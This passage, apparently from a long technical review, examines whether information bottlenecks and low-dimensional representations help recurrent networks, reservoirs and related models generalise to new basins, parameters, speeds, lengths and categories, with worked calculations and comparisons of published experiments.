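These reservoirs had no bottleneck, and the ridge penalty hardly acted as one. In the Duffing experiment the penalty was 10⁻⁸, so by the formula for ridge regression even a weak direction with a mean squared activity of 0.0001 kept 99.99 per cent of its weight. Norton and colleagues suggest that least squares itself has a helpful bias, because when many readouts fit the data it gives the one with the smallest weights, which may correspond to a simpler system. However, the Duffing reservoir had 75 weights to fit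 to almost 5,000 samples, so there were not many equally good solutions. The bias may matter more in larger reservoirs.

### The proof that fitting the data is not enough

A theorem from 2024 seems to rule these results out. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, call a problem strictly learnable if every model that reproduces the training basins perfectly also reproduces the unseen ones. They proved that a system with several attractors is not strictly learnable when the candidate models include every smooth system of equations. (The theorem also needs a mild condition, that trajectories in the unseen region don't eventually pass through every part of it.) The Duffing oscillator illustrates the proof:

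1. Take the true equations, and suppose that the training data cover the left basin perfectly.
2. Choose a small disc inside the right basin that excludes the resting point, such as a disc of radius 0.5 around position 2 and velocity 0.
3. Inside the disc, replace the equations with others that pull trajectories towards its centre, and blend the two sets of equations smoothly near the edge.
4. The altered system is identical to the true one throughout the left basin, so its training error is zero. But it has a false resting point, where trajectories from the centre of the disc get stuck.
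5. The centre of the disc can be at infinitely many places, so infinitely many wrong models fit the training data perfectly.

The argument depends on an extremely broad class of models. A reservoir with 75 units and fixed random weights can't produce an arbitrary patch in an arbitrary place, because training changes only the readout. The theorem also concerns all the models that fit the data, whereas training produces one of them. If training tends to produce smooth, simple models, it can succeed even though bad alternatives exist. Göring and colleagues allow for this by defining a distribution of errors over all the models that fit, and they treat the biases of the training method as a separate question.

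Norton and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the theorem. They do conflict with the accompanying experiments, in which Göring and colleagues trained three kinds of model, including a reservoir, on one basin of the Duffing oscillator with the same constants. All three failed to find the other resting point. When the training data covered both basins, all three succeeded, so the models were capable of representing the system. The two reservoir experiments differ in several ways:

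| | Norton and colleagues | Göring and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 75 | 500 |
| Training trajectories | 10 | 4 |
| Length of each trajectory | 5 time units | 40 time units |
| Ridge penalty | 10⁻⁸ | None |
| Largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weights | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Observations before the forecast | 10 | 1 |

Neither paper isolates the cause, but the length of the trajectories is a good candidate. Near a resting point, the Duffing oscillator's swings shrink by a factor of about 150 in 20 time units, so at least half of each 40-unit trajectory shows a system almost at rest. The shorter trajectories consist mostly of movement. Starting from one observation also handicaps a reservoir with a long memory, because its state has had no time to adjust to the new trajectory. Without a ridge penalty, the readout weights can also become very large, which amplifies small errors when the network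 runs in closed loop.

Networks trained by gradient descent could also forget a basin they had learned. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both basins and continued to train them on the left basin alone. The error on the left barely changed, but the error on the right rose about 20-fold. Without data from the right basin, many directions in weight space no longer affected the training error, and the weights drifted along them. A reservoir avoids this forgetting because its readout is computed in a single calculation.

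Göring and colleagues found one reliable way to generalise across basins, which was to restrict the form of the equations. They used SINDy, a method that builds equations from a list of candidate terms such as x, y and x³. If the list includes the correct terms, a single trajectory from one basin is usually enough to determine the whole system. The method failed on the Duffing oscillator when the list lacked the cubic term. This prior knowledge constrains the laws of motion without requiring a low-dimensional representation of the state.

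### Past a tipping point

In June 2026, researchers from the same group studied generalisation to new parameter values instead of new basins. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) start from networks that learn many versions of one system together. Each weight has the form θ₀ + lθ₁, where all versions share θ₀ and θ₁, and l is a number, called a feature, that training infers for each version. Earlier researchers had found that these features often track the system's real control parameter. Moving the feature beyond its training range should then reproduce the system at new parameter values, but in practice the networks usually needed retraining on data from the new regime.

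One cause is that a single feature changes both the weights and the offsets. In the one-variable system dz/dt = −(a + bl)z + (d + el), for example, the resting point z = (d + el)/(a + bl) approaches the constant e/b as the feature l grows. In the Lorenz system, however, the resting points keep moving outwards in proportion to √(ρ − 1), while the strength of one of the connections grows in proportion to ρ. Trede and colleagues therefore use two features, one for the weights, which determine how disturbances grow or shrink, and one for the offsets, which only move the resting points.

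The test used the Selkov model, a pair of equations that can either come to rest or oscillate. All 15 training versions came to rest. A network with two separate features correctly predicted that oscillations would begin as the parameter fell below the training range and stop at still lower values. A second feature that could affect every weight did not have the same benefit.

Generalisation can also fail because a feature influences far more weights than it should. In the Lorenz system, ρ multiplies a single term, but in an unconstrained network the feature l can alter every connection. Any unneeded influence, even if small in training, grows with l outside the training range. Trede and colleagues added a penalty that drives most of these influences to zero and constrained them to be low-rank. They trained on 16 values of ρ from 5 to 22.5, all in the non-chaotic regime, and tested up to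 35. At ρ = 29, the constrained recurrent network produced the butterfly-shaped chaotic attractor, while the unconstrained one settled to a fixed point.

The low-rank limit here applies to how the feature alters the weights, and the hidden state stays as wide as before. In the continuous-time version of the Lorenz experiment, the network had 12 latent variables for a three-variable system. The low-rank limit is a much narrower constraint than a bottleneck because it restricts what can differ between conditions, but not what the network can represent within each condition.

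To extrapolate a feature to new conditions, Trede and colleagues fit a curve that relates it to the known values of the control parameter. Someone still has to supply the new value, as with Kim and colleagues' control input. Trede and colleagues also assume that the parameter enters the equations in a simple way and affects few terms. Networks that predict in discrete steps have an additional error that grows with the square of the parameter, so Trede and colleagues derive a limit on how far such a network can extrapolate reliably.

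### Building in the symmetry

Researchers who know which transformations to expect can design the network to handle them. Keller's moving-bump counterexample showed that ordinary recurrent networks aren't equivariant to motion. To fix this, Keller proposed a network that keeps several copies of its hidden state, one for each of a chosen set of velocities, and shifts each copy by its velocity at every step.

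When the input is a moving bump, the copy that moves at the same speed builds up one tall bump instead of a trail. If the input moves one pixel per step, the copy with velocity 1 holds what the copy with velocity 0 would hold for a stationary input. The states for the two inputs therefore match once the copies are reordered, except at the edges of the chosen set of velocities, where one copy has no counterpart.

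Keller tested the design on images that move over time, such as drifting handwritten digits. It learned faster than otherwise similar networks without this built-in structure, and it did better on sequences longer than those in training and on velocities absent from training. The improvement on unseen velocities follows largely from the design, because the network already has a copy of its state for those velocities. Unlike a bottleneck, the design enlarges the state. With five velocities in each of two directions, the network needs 25 copies.

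Forecasts can also be equivariant to Rajpal and Goodman's rotations without a narrow layer. The straight-line rule 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁ is one example, since rotating both samples rotates the forecast in the same way. Hemmer and colleagues' model is equivariant too, because rotating the recording and the state together doesn't change which recorded point is closest. Its parameter *a* is a single number, so it needs no refitting after a rotation. The model requires a recording of the new system, but Rajpal and Goodman's reservoir also receives the recent history of each new sequence.

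### Low dimension without a constraint

A defender of the bottleneck could reply that these networks compress their activity even without a narrow layer. This is partly true, since Hawes and Nolan's full-rank networks and the networks with divisive normalisation both did.

Reservoirs show a similar effect without any training of their recurrent weights. In Norton and colleagues' reservoirs, the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weights is 0.4, so an input's influence falls to about 6 per cent after three steps. The state therefore depends almost entirely on the last few inputs. Since the Duffing oscillator has no randomness, its current position and velocity determine those inputs. The activity of all 75 units must lie close to a surface with an intrinsic dimension of two, whatever the random weights are. More generally, Norton and colleagues write that once a driven reservoir's starting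 state no longer affects it, the reservoir moves along a surface that corresponds to the attractor of the system driving it.

However, simplicity that arises without a bottleneck isn't always useful. Göring and colleagues found that untrained recurrent networks all had a single resting point when given the small random weights that researchers normally use. Larger starting weights gave richer behaviour but made the networks almost impossible to train. Göring's team argues that this bias towards simple dynamics makes it harder to learn systems with several attractors.

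A reservoir with a low intrinsic dimension can also still need more than a few principal components. If its two-dimensional surface were flat, and its position on that surface were a linear function of the oscillator's state, a linear readout could produce only linear dynamics, which can't have two separate stable resting points as the Duffing oscillator does. The readout has to construct the oscillator's cubic term from the way the surface bends into other directions. That term is small, changing the velocity by only 0.125 per step at x = 5, when velocities range up to 10.

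## Evidence that new conditions call for more dimensions

A bottleneck does harm if it discards low-variance directions that affect the output, such as those a readout uses to build the Duffing oscillator's cubic term. Hawes and Nolan found many such directions in trained recurrent networks. A few strong patterns in the recurrent weights accounted for most of the reward under the training conditions, but under new conditions the networks relied on more than a hundred weak ones.

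### Integrating speed to find a reward

The task copies an experiment on mice. A simulated agent moves along a track 200 units long and has to stop in a reward zone between positions 95 and 105. At every step it chooses to stop or go. If it goes, it moves forward at a random speed, which the network receives as an input at the next step. Other inputs mark the dark stretches at the two ends of the track and the delivery of a reward. On half of the trials, a cue also signals when the agent is in the zone. On the uncued trials, the agent has to add up its speeds to work out its position, which is called path integration.

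The first dark stretch ends at position 30, so an agent that measures distance from there must travel 70 units to reach the middle of the zone. If its estimate of that distance is off by more than about 7 per cent, it misses the zone.

Hawes and Nolan trained the networks by reinforcement learning, with 20 points for a stop in the zone and a penalty of 0.2 for an unnecessary stop. They put no constraint on the recurrent weights. Most of their analysis concerns one network of 512 ReLU units, but they repeated key tests on networks with different sizes, activation functions and starting weights. When they halved or doubled the speeds, the intact network still stopped in the right place. An agent that had learned to wait a fixed number of steps would have stopped far too early at half speed. The network had learned a rule that holds outside its training distribution.

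### Removing weak dimensions

Hawes and Nolan tested which dimensions this rule depends on by removing some of them while the network was running. At each step, they expressed the hidden state in principal components, set the weaker ones to zero, and converted the result back into 512 unit values. The network used these values to choose its action and compute its next state, so the procedure works like a bottleneck inside the recurrent loop.

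Four components were enough to track the agent's position, but with only four its behaviour suffered. To earn more than 99 per cent of the reward, the network needed 15 components at the training speeds and more than 35 at new speeds. The third component, which carried information about speed, seemed to matter only at new speeds.

A component's share of the variance was a poor guide to its importance. The sixth component held 4.1 per cent of the variance, but removing it alone cut performance on uncued trials by 93 per cent. Still, 35 components are few for a network of 512 units, and a bottleneck of 50 dimensions might have kept everything the agent needed. The risk comes from setting the width to what is sufficient in training, which here would have been 15.

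The recurrent weights needed many more dimensions than the activity did. Hawes and Nolan split the weight matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₅₁₂u₅₁₂v₅₁₂ᵀ

They call each term a mode. It has the same form as the rank-one matrix m nᵀ described earlier, with u in place of m and v in place of n, and the singular value s sets its strength. The modes are ordered from strongest to weakest, and keeping only the first k gives the closest rank-k matrix to the original.

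Activity in the two leading modes followed the agent's position closely and contained almost no information about speed. The output directions of these modes matched the first two principal components of the activity. The later modes carried less information about position, and some carried much more about speed. Each later mode is weak, but there are 510 of them, so if the two leading modes are 5.2 times as strong as the average of the rest, they hold only about a tenth of the sum of the squared weights.

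With five modes, the network earned more than 75 per cent of the reward at the training speeds. Its first stops on uncued trials fell in the right area, but it then kept stopping after the zone. The network needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99 per cent. At half speed, a network with 128 modes earned nothing on uncued trials, because it either never stopped or overshot the zone. It still did well when the cue was present, so the failure was in path integration, not the ability to stop.

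At double speed, the network needed more than 128 modes to match the full-rank version on the position of the first stop. Judged by reward alone, some low-rank versions appeared to do better than at the training speeds, but their first stops came systematically too early. Reward can mislead because an agent that stops repeatedly can still hit the zone by luck, with a small penalty each time.

### How the weak modes correct errors

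Hawes and Nolan traced these failures to a single update. They moved the agent at constant speed, changed the speed for one step, and compared the activity in the two leading modes with the value that a perfect path integrator would have:

1. Immediately after the change, even the full-rank network was wrong. Depending on the position, its estimate either overshot or undershot.
2. One step later, the full-rank network had returned to the correct value.
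3. When the researchers cut the network to its two leading modes just before that second step, the error remained.
4. Four modes reduced the error, but it took more than 224 to correct it as well as the full network did.

A likely reason for the initial error is that a speed signal enters through fixed input weights, so it pushes the state in the same direction wherever the agent is. The network represents positions along a loop, where the forward direction changes with position, so a fixed push can't be right everywhere. At the next step, the recurrent weights can combine the speed information in the later modes with the current position to adjust the estimate.

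Removing connections between modes supported this account. Each leading mode has a connection to itself that maintains the position estimate. At half speed, the agent earned no reward on uncued trials when the researchers removed either of these self-connections. Removing the self-connection of any mode from the fourth onwards had no effect. The inputs from the later modes to the leading two were individually weak, but performance quickly fell to zero as the researchers removed more of them. Removing inputs to the later modes had little effect.

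A two-dimensional version gave similar results. The agent had to navigate a maze to a reward zone that depended on one of five context signals. At each step, it could move in one of eight directions or stop. The first two principal components explained 66 per cent of the variance. With 64 modes, the network earned the maximum reward with and without a cue, but it took less efficient routes, and its activity gave a poor estimate of the agent's position. The routes and the position estimate improved as the researchers restored more modes. In the single-step test, the error in the leading mode stayed below 0.2 units at full rank but exceeded 1.0 at rank two. These results show that weak modes improve precision in a familiar maze, but not that they help in an unfamiliar one.

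### Cutting a trained network and training a small one

All of this shows what one kind of trained network uses. It doesn't show what a network would learn if it had only a few modes from the start. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, showed how far apart those two things can be. They trained networks of 100 units, without constraints, on two tasks. One was to add up whichever of two noisy signals a context input selected, and the other was to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. Keeping the strongest singular modes, as Hawes and Nolan did, an example network needed 88 modes for the first task and 86 for the second. (The criterion was an error of no more than four times that of the full network.)

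But performance changed in jumps as modes were added. One network handled a pair of conditions correctly with 60 modes, but with 61 it gave the same answer to both. The extra mode slightly changed the state's movement early in the trial, which sent it to the wrong endpoint. The number of modes a cut network needs to recover can therefore depend on small, incidental effects like this one.

Krause and colleagues then chose the directions in the weight matrix whose removal would change the next state most, measured at many points that the activity passes through during the task. With the directions chosen this way, a rank of 15 was enough for the first task and 29 for the second. Most of the structure in the weights was irrelevant to the trained task, although removing directions by strength had made it look essential.

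Hawes and Nolan's 224 modes may likewise overstate how many dimensions their network needs. But Krause and colleagues measured performance on the tasks the networks had learned, and their method worked much worse when they picked the points at random instead of along the network's usual paths. A new condition may move the network's state away from those paths, and directions that such a method discards as irrelevant in training could then be needed to correct errors at new speeds.

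Many of the weak modes in Hawes and Nolan's networks may also be left over from the random initial weights and put to use during training. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2020), gradient descent changed the recurrent weights by an amount that a low-rank matrix could describe, even though nothing in the training limited the rank. A trained matrix is then roughly its random initial matrix, which gives it full rank, plus a low-rank change. Random connections mix speed and position in hundreds of ways, much as a reservoir does, and training would only have to adjust how the leading modes draw on these mixtures.

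If so, the network depends on its weak modes because they were available, and a network without them might have found another way to correct its errors. Testing this would require training networks at several fixed ranks on the same task and comparing their performance at new speeds. Hawes and Nolan trained only unconstrained networks, and say it is unclear why reinforcement learning produces this mixture of strong and weak modes.

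### Why some low-rank networks still extrapolate

Tumma and colleagues came closer to the missing test with their game-playing networks. They also kept only the strongest modes of a matrix, but did so before training, when the matrix was still random. Training then adjusted the remaining factors, so the network never came to depend on the discarded modes. Many of these networks did at least as well as full-rank ones on damaged images.

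The tasks also differ in how long errors last. In the Atari games, the right move usually depends on the last few frames, so an old error soon stops mattering. In path integration, an uncorrected error stays in the position estimate until the end of the trial. At half speed, the agent also needs about twice as many steps to reach the reward zone, so errors have more time to build up. Beiran and colleagues' timing networks extrapolated at rank two, but their cue was constant within each trial, and the test of extrapolation was whether their intervals kept rising smoothly with the cue. A path integrator could meet the same standard and still miss the reward zone on every trial.

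Whether removing weak directions helps also depends on what they contain. On damaged images, they mostly pass on disturbances, so removing these directions protects the network. In Hawes and Nolan's agent, they carry the speed information that corrects the position. A rule that removes directions because they are weak would remove both the disturbances and the speed information.

Unlike either kind of cut, Rajpal and Goodman's bottleneck sits outside the recurrent loop. A reservoir with such a layer would keep all its internal corrections, and the layer could do harm only by discarding information the readout needs. Hawes and Nolan's results are therefore stronger evidence against limiting recurrent weights after training than against adding a trained layer before the readout.

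### Rare features in image networks

*Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Schoots and Cope, 2023) reports evidence from feedforward networks against the idea that a bottleneck improves generalisation. Schoots and Cope trained an encoder to turn an image into a string of 64 to 512 bits, and a second network to read the string and pick out the original image from a set of 3 to 20. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested them on other kinds of image.

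They then blanked out up to a quarter of the bits, choosing them by entropy. A bit that is 1 in half of the images has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is 1 in only 1 per cent of them has an entropy of about 0.08. They reasoned that a rare feature appears too seldom for a network to learn when it applies. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three data sets where the networks had done worse than on CIFAR-10.

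| Bits removed | Tissue samples | Handwritten digits | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | −2.0 | +9.4 | +3.0 |
| Random choice | +3.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Highest entropy | −7.8 | −16.6 | −18.5 |

Removing low-entropy bits helped on two of the three data sets, and removing high-entropy bits hurt on all of them. This gives some support to compression, since discarding part of the representation improved performance on unfamiliar data. The support for discarding low-entropy bits in particular is weak, because removing bits at random helped almost as much on average and the effects varied widely between networks. Schoots and Cope could not explain why removing bits also slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself.

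The finding is compatible with Hawes and Nolan's, even apart from the difference in architecture. A low-entropy bit rarely changes, whereas the weak modes in the path-integration network contribute a little at every step. A feature that seldom appears in training is a more plausible source of errors than one the network uses all the time.

### Capacity and longer sequences

Longer sequences are another kind of new condition. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, studied them with recurrent Transformers, which are not RNNs in the sense used so far. A recurrent Transformer processes all the items of a sequence together, applying the same block of layers repeatedly. It keeps a vector for every item, so it never has to compress the past into a single state as an RNN does.

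The task starts with five people who each hold a ball of a different colour. The model reads a list of swaps between pairs of people and must predict who holds which ball at the end. Jung and colleagues trained the model on lists of 2 to 10 swaps, with one pass through the block per swap. They counted an answer as correct only if all five balls were right. The table shows how performance on longer lists changed with the width of each vector and the number of layers in the block.

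| Width | Layers in the block | Parameters | Correct, 11–19 swaps | Correct, 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 0.24 million | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1 | 0.94 million | 96.4% | 12.1% |
| 512 | 1 | 3.71 million | 98.0% | 15.1% |
| 128 | 4 | 0.83 million | 98.2% | 23.1% |
| 256 | 4 | 3.31 million | 99.4% | 35.1% |

Larger models extrapolated further, but only part of the gain came from width. Quadrupling the width raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 4.6 to 15.1 per cent, while using four layers at the original width raised it to 23.1 per cent with far fewer parameters than the wider model. An ordinary Transformer with 12 separate layers got none of these lists right. On 40 to 80 swaps, every model was close to chance.

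The narrow models can't have been limited by memory, because five balls can be arranged in only 120 ways, and about 7 bits can record the current state however long the list of swaps is. The extra width and depth must help the model compute the swaps reliably, so the amount of information a model needs to store doesn't fully explain why more dimensions help.

The largest model's computation gets worse as list length moves away from the training range. If it made mistakes at a constant rate per swap, 99.4 per cent accuracy on lists of about 15 swaps would imply nearly 99 per cent on lists of 30, but it got 35.1 per cent right on lists of 20 to 40. The input format mattered even more than model size. When several words described each swap instead of a single token, the smallest model either failed to learn the task or got at most 0.3 per cent right on lists of 11 to 19.

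### Learning new categories

Theorists have worked out when high-dimensional representations help with categories a network has never seen. Their results concern a fixed representation, such as the last layer of a feedforward image network, from which a new linear readout learns those categories.

Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, describe the images of one category as a cloud of points. With a few examples of each of two new categories, a simple readout averages the examples and assigns a new image to the nearer average. Suppose that the clouds have equal size and that their spread doesn't lie along the line between their centres. The probability of a mistake is then the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds

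½ d² √(mD),

where d is the distance between the centres divided by the clouds' radius, m is the number of examples per category, and D is the participation ratio of a cloud. With d = 0.5 and five examples, the error is about 19 per cent at D = 10 and 4 per cent at D = 40.

More dimensions help because the examples and the new image deviate at random from their categories' centres. In a space with many dimensions, these deviations are nearly perpendicular, so they seldom make the new image look closer to the wrong category's average. In a space with few dimensions, they often line up, which makes this error more common.

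Extra dimensions help with new categories, but fewer dimensions are better when a readout has to separate many categories that the network already knows. According to Li and colleagues, the number of known categories that N units can separate is roughly N(1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the radius of the clouds relative to the distance between them and D is the dimension, defined slightly differently here. With 500 units and R = 1, a readout can separate about 100 categories at D = 10 but only 50 at D = 20.

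Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived an error formula for readouts that learn many tasks with the same underlying variables. Dimension appears in the formula only as a product with the number of training examples, so doubling the dimension helps as much as doubling the examples if everything else is equal. The benefit fades once examples are plentiful. In practice, though, spreading activity over more dimensions tends to weaken its correlation with the underlying variables, so the best representation early in learning is lower-dimensional than the best one later on.

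In most experiments on feedforward image networks, those with higher-dimensional representations tended to learn new categories better. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks with higher-dimensional activity were better at learning new categories. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compared networks that had nearly the same accuracy on their training categories. The networks that represented each of these categories in fewer dimensions did worse when a new readout was trained on other categories.

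Dimension didn't predict generalisation under every shift. When Chou and colleagues added noise, blur-like distortions or brightness changes to images of familiar categories, accuracy on the clean images best predicted accuracy on the altered ones, and dimension was not a reliable predictor. This fits the finding that low-rank networks did better on damaged Atari images. High dimension alone also isn't enough, since untrained networks have very high-dimensional activity and generalise poorly.

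The benefit for new categories depends on fitting a new readout, which can use directions that the old one ignored. Hawes and Nolan's agent and Rajpal and Goodman's reservoir both keep their readouts fixed when conditions change, so an extra dimension helps them only if the network learned a way to use it during training.

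## Whether the bottleneck itself causes the gain in the reservoir experiment

Rajpal and Goodman's fixed readout has ten outputs, so each forecast depends on at most ten weighted sums of the reservoir's activity, with or without a bottleneck layer. At the width that worked best, ten units, the layer therefore compresses the reservoir's state no more than the readout does by itself. This weakens their main inference, that an information bottleneck is necessary for generalisation, which they base on the network's failure without the layer.

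The calculations below follow from the architecture and sampling in Rajpal and Goodman's methods section, but the paper doesn't include them. It also doesn't link to any code, so some details of the training remain unclear.

### A ten-unit layer rules out no readout

Without the layer, the forecast is ŷ = Dh, where h is the activity of the 500 reservoir units and D is a 10 × 500 matrix. With a layer of ten units, it is ŷ = CVh, where V is 10 × 500 and C is 10 × 10. For any direct readout D, setting V = D and C to the identity matrix gives a bottleneck network with the same forecast for every input. Conversely, any V and C multiply to give a 10 × 500 matrix, which could serve as a direct readout. The two designs can therefore express exactly the same functions, and so can a network with a layer wider than ten units. (In *Invariance before structure*, their follow-up paper, Rajpal and Goodman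 also add a constant to each bottleneck unit, which a direct readout can match with a constant of its own.)

So no bottleneck network can have a smaller squared error on the training data than the best direct readout. The bottleneck layer can only have helped by leading training to a different matrix. The slight rise in error beyond ten units must also come from training, because the extra units add no new functions.

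In a direct readout, the ridge penalty applies to all 5,000 weights in D. With the layer, it applies only to the 100 weights in C, and Rajpal and Goodman mention no penalty on V. Enlarging V tenfold would let C shrink tenfold, which would cut the penalty to a hundredth. With enough training, the bottleneck network could therefore get arbitrarily close to the solution of a direct readout with no penalty, so the explicit penalty is unlikely to be what protects it from overfitting.

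The gain more plausibly comes from stopping training early. At the start V is random, so the regression fits only 100 weights to ten random sums of the reservoir's activity. The Adam optimiser then adjusts V for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, usually moving each weight by at most about 0.001 per update. If each epoch is one update, as the twelve training sequences in the follow-up suggest, few weights in V move by much more than 0.1 in total.

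A readout needs large weights to use a weak direction of the reservoir's state. If the activity along a direction has a standard deviation of 0.001, it takes a weight of 100 to change the forecast by 0.1. Training can't easily reach such weights in a hundred small steps, but the regression formula for a direct readout gives them in one step if the penalty α is small. This direction keeps 99 per cent of its least-squares weight with α = 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 per cent with α = 0.001. If early stopping explains the gain, a direct readout with a larger penalty should generalise about as well as the bottleneck network.

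### Why narrower layers did worse

Below ten units, the layer does rule out some readouts. The product CV then has a rank of at most k, the number of bottleneck units. Statisticians call a linear regression with this constraint reduced-rank regression, as *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (2025) notes. Its effect on the rotation task is easy to calculate:

1. As explained earlier, every forecast lies in the same k-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional input space.
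2. A random rotation makes the signal equally likely to point in any direction. Averaged over rotations, each of the ten dimensions therefore holds a tenth of the signal's mean square.
3. The slice holds k/10 of the mean square on average, and the network misses at least the remaining 1 − k/10, however well it is trained.
4. Adding a constant to the forecast doesn't help, because a rotation and its opposite are equally likely, so the signal averages to zero.

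Averaged over many rotations, the network therefore misses at least 90 per cent of the signal with one unit, 70 per cent with three and 10 per cent with nine. A single rotation could by chance place the trajectory almost inside the slice. Training can also fit the slice to the training rotations, but not to unseen ones.

As this calculation predicts, Rajpal and Goodman found that the error fell steadily as the layer widened, up to ten units. If the layer helped by isolating the three underlying variables, the error would be expected to level off at three units. *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports this kind of levelling off in a case where one set of variables affects another only through a ten-dimensional summary. Performance improved until the layer had ten units and then stayed level, both in a linear version with 50 input variables and in a nonlinear one with 100.

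The best width was larger in the reservoir experiment because a fixed readout had to cover every orientation. If the experimenters refitted the readout to each new rotation, three units could be enough, because the layer would hold the next values of the three underlying variables and the readout would hold the rotation matrix R. This would directly test whether the layer finds a latent space common to all rotations.

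### What an accurate layer has to look like

At width ten, requiring accuracy under every rotation nearly determines the layer's activity. Rotating the whole input sequence by a 10 × 10 rotation matrix Q also rotates the correct next value by Q, so an accurate forecast must rotate the same way. If C is invertible, the layer's activity is z = C⁻¹ŷ, which is the forecast in different coordinates. Rotating the input therefore changes z to C⁻¹QCz, so the layer is equivariant.

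As the circle example showed, a strictly invariant layer can't do the task. Its best forecast under all rotations would be zero, which misses the entire signal.

The relation z = C⁻¹ŷ also explains two findings that Rajpal and Goodman take as evidence of a learned latent space: three-dimensional activity within a sequence and high similarity to the true state. Any accurate forecaster with ten outputs has both properties, whether it has learned the dynamics or uses a much simpler rule.

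### How well very simple rules do

Two such rules are persistence, which repeats the last value, and linear extrapolation, which predicts 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁. Both turn with the input, and neither contains any information about a particular system.

Their errors depend only on the signal's autocorrelation ρ. For a signal with a variance of 1 and no noise, the mean squared errors are

persistence: 2 − 2ρ(1)

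linear extrapolation: 6 − 8ρ(1) + 2ρ(2),

where ρ(1) and ρ(2) are the autocorrelations at delays of one and two samples. Rajpal and Goodman choose the sampling so that the autocorrelation falls to 1/e after N_τ samples. A smooth curve with this property is ρ(k) = exp(−(k/N_τ)²). At N_τ = 20, it gives ρ(1) = 0.99750 and ρ(2) = 0.99005, and the errors follow from the formulas.

If each observation has independent noise with variance σ², the persistence error includes the noise from two observations, which adds 2σ². Linear extrapolation doubles the noise in the last observation, which quadruples its variance, so the noise adds (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ² to its error.

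| N_τ | Noise (σ) | Persistence | Linear extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.00007 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.060 |

At N_τ = 20 without noise, persistence misses 0.5 per cent of the signal's variance, and linear extrapolation misses less than 0.01 per cent. A nine-unit layer misses at least 10 per cent, however well it is trained.

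The autocorrelation curve is an assumption, but it can be checked on the Lissajous curve, whose equations are simple enough for an exact calculation. At N_τ = 20, persistence leaves 0.4 per cent of that curve's variance unexplained, and linear extrapolation leaves about 0.002 per cent. Chaotic systems are less regular. The Lorenz system, for example, has some fast turns, so its errors would differ somewhat from those in the table.

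Both rules also reproduce the general pattern of the July results. Their errors grow as N_τ falls, and at a given N_τ they should be similar on training systems, new rotations and held-out systems, because the sampling gives the systems similar autocorrelations. The ratio of generalisation loss to validation loss would then be close to 1, as Rajpal and Goodman found, so the ratio doesn't show that their network has learned anything about dynamics. Rajpal and Goodman don't compare the network with either rule.

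Linear extrapolation is more accurate than persistence when the noise level σ is below about 0.035, and less accurate above that. Fitting a straight line to the last five values is a compromise, with an error of about 0.022 at σ = 0.1. No method can have an error below σ², or 0.01 here, because the noise in the next observation is unpredictable. The July paper doesn't give the noise level. The follow-up uses noise-free input for its main results and σ = 0.1 in a second version.

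A noisy task would better test whether the network has found the low-dimensional structure. A network that inferred from recent inputs which three dimensions the trajectory occupies could discard the noise in the other seven. With persistence, this would reduce the added error from 2σ² to 1.3σ², which neither simple rule can do. Compression would then have a clear benefit, but the network would have to infer a different three-dimensional subspace for each sequence, which a fixed linear layer can't do without the reservoir's nonlinear memory.

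Even success on unfamiliar chaotic systems over long horizons doesn't require a learned model of dynamics. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, tested a method that needs no training. It takes the last few values of a series, finds the most similar earlier stretch, and copies what came next. They compared it with six pretrained forecasting models, the largest with 500 million parameters, on 135 chaotic systems. The copying method had the lowest error and the most accurate long-run distribution of forecast values.

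### How a reservoir can produce a straight-line forecast

Bollt (2020), in *On Explaining the Surprising Success of Reservoir Computing Forecaster of Chaos?*, shows how a reservoir can implement rules of this kind. For small values, tanh(s) is close to s, so a reservoir with weak inputs and weak recurrent connections is almost linear. Its forecast is then a weighted sum of past inputs:

ŷₜ₊₁ = a₁yₜ + a₂yₜ₋₁ + a₃yₜ₋₂ + …, with aⱼ = DWʲ⁻¹U.

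W and U are the recurrent and input weights, and each aⱼ is a 10 × 10 matrix. (A leak rate below 1 only changes which matrix is used as W.) Econometricians call this a vector autoregression. Persistence is the case where a₁ = Id and the other matrices are zero, and linear extrapolation is the case where a₁ = 2·Id, a₂ = −Id and the rest are zero.

A 500-unit reservoir is easily large enough for such a solution. Each past input imposes ten conditions on the 500 weights of each output, so in principle a readout can set the effect of the last 50 inputs exactly. A bottleneck network can do the same with V = D and C = Id, so that its ten units hold the straight-line forecast.

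In Bollt's experiments, a linear reservoir made reasonable short-term forecasts of the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic benchmark generated by an equation with a delay. A nonlinear reservoir was much better at forecasting further ahead.

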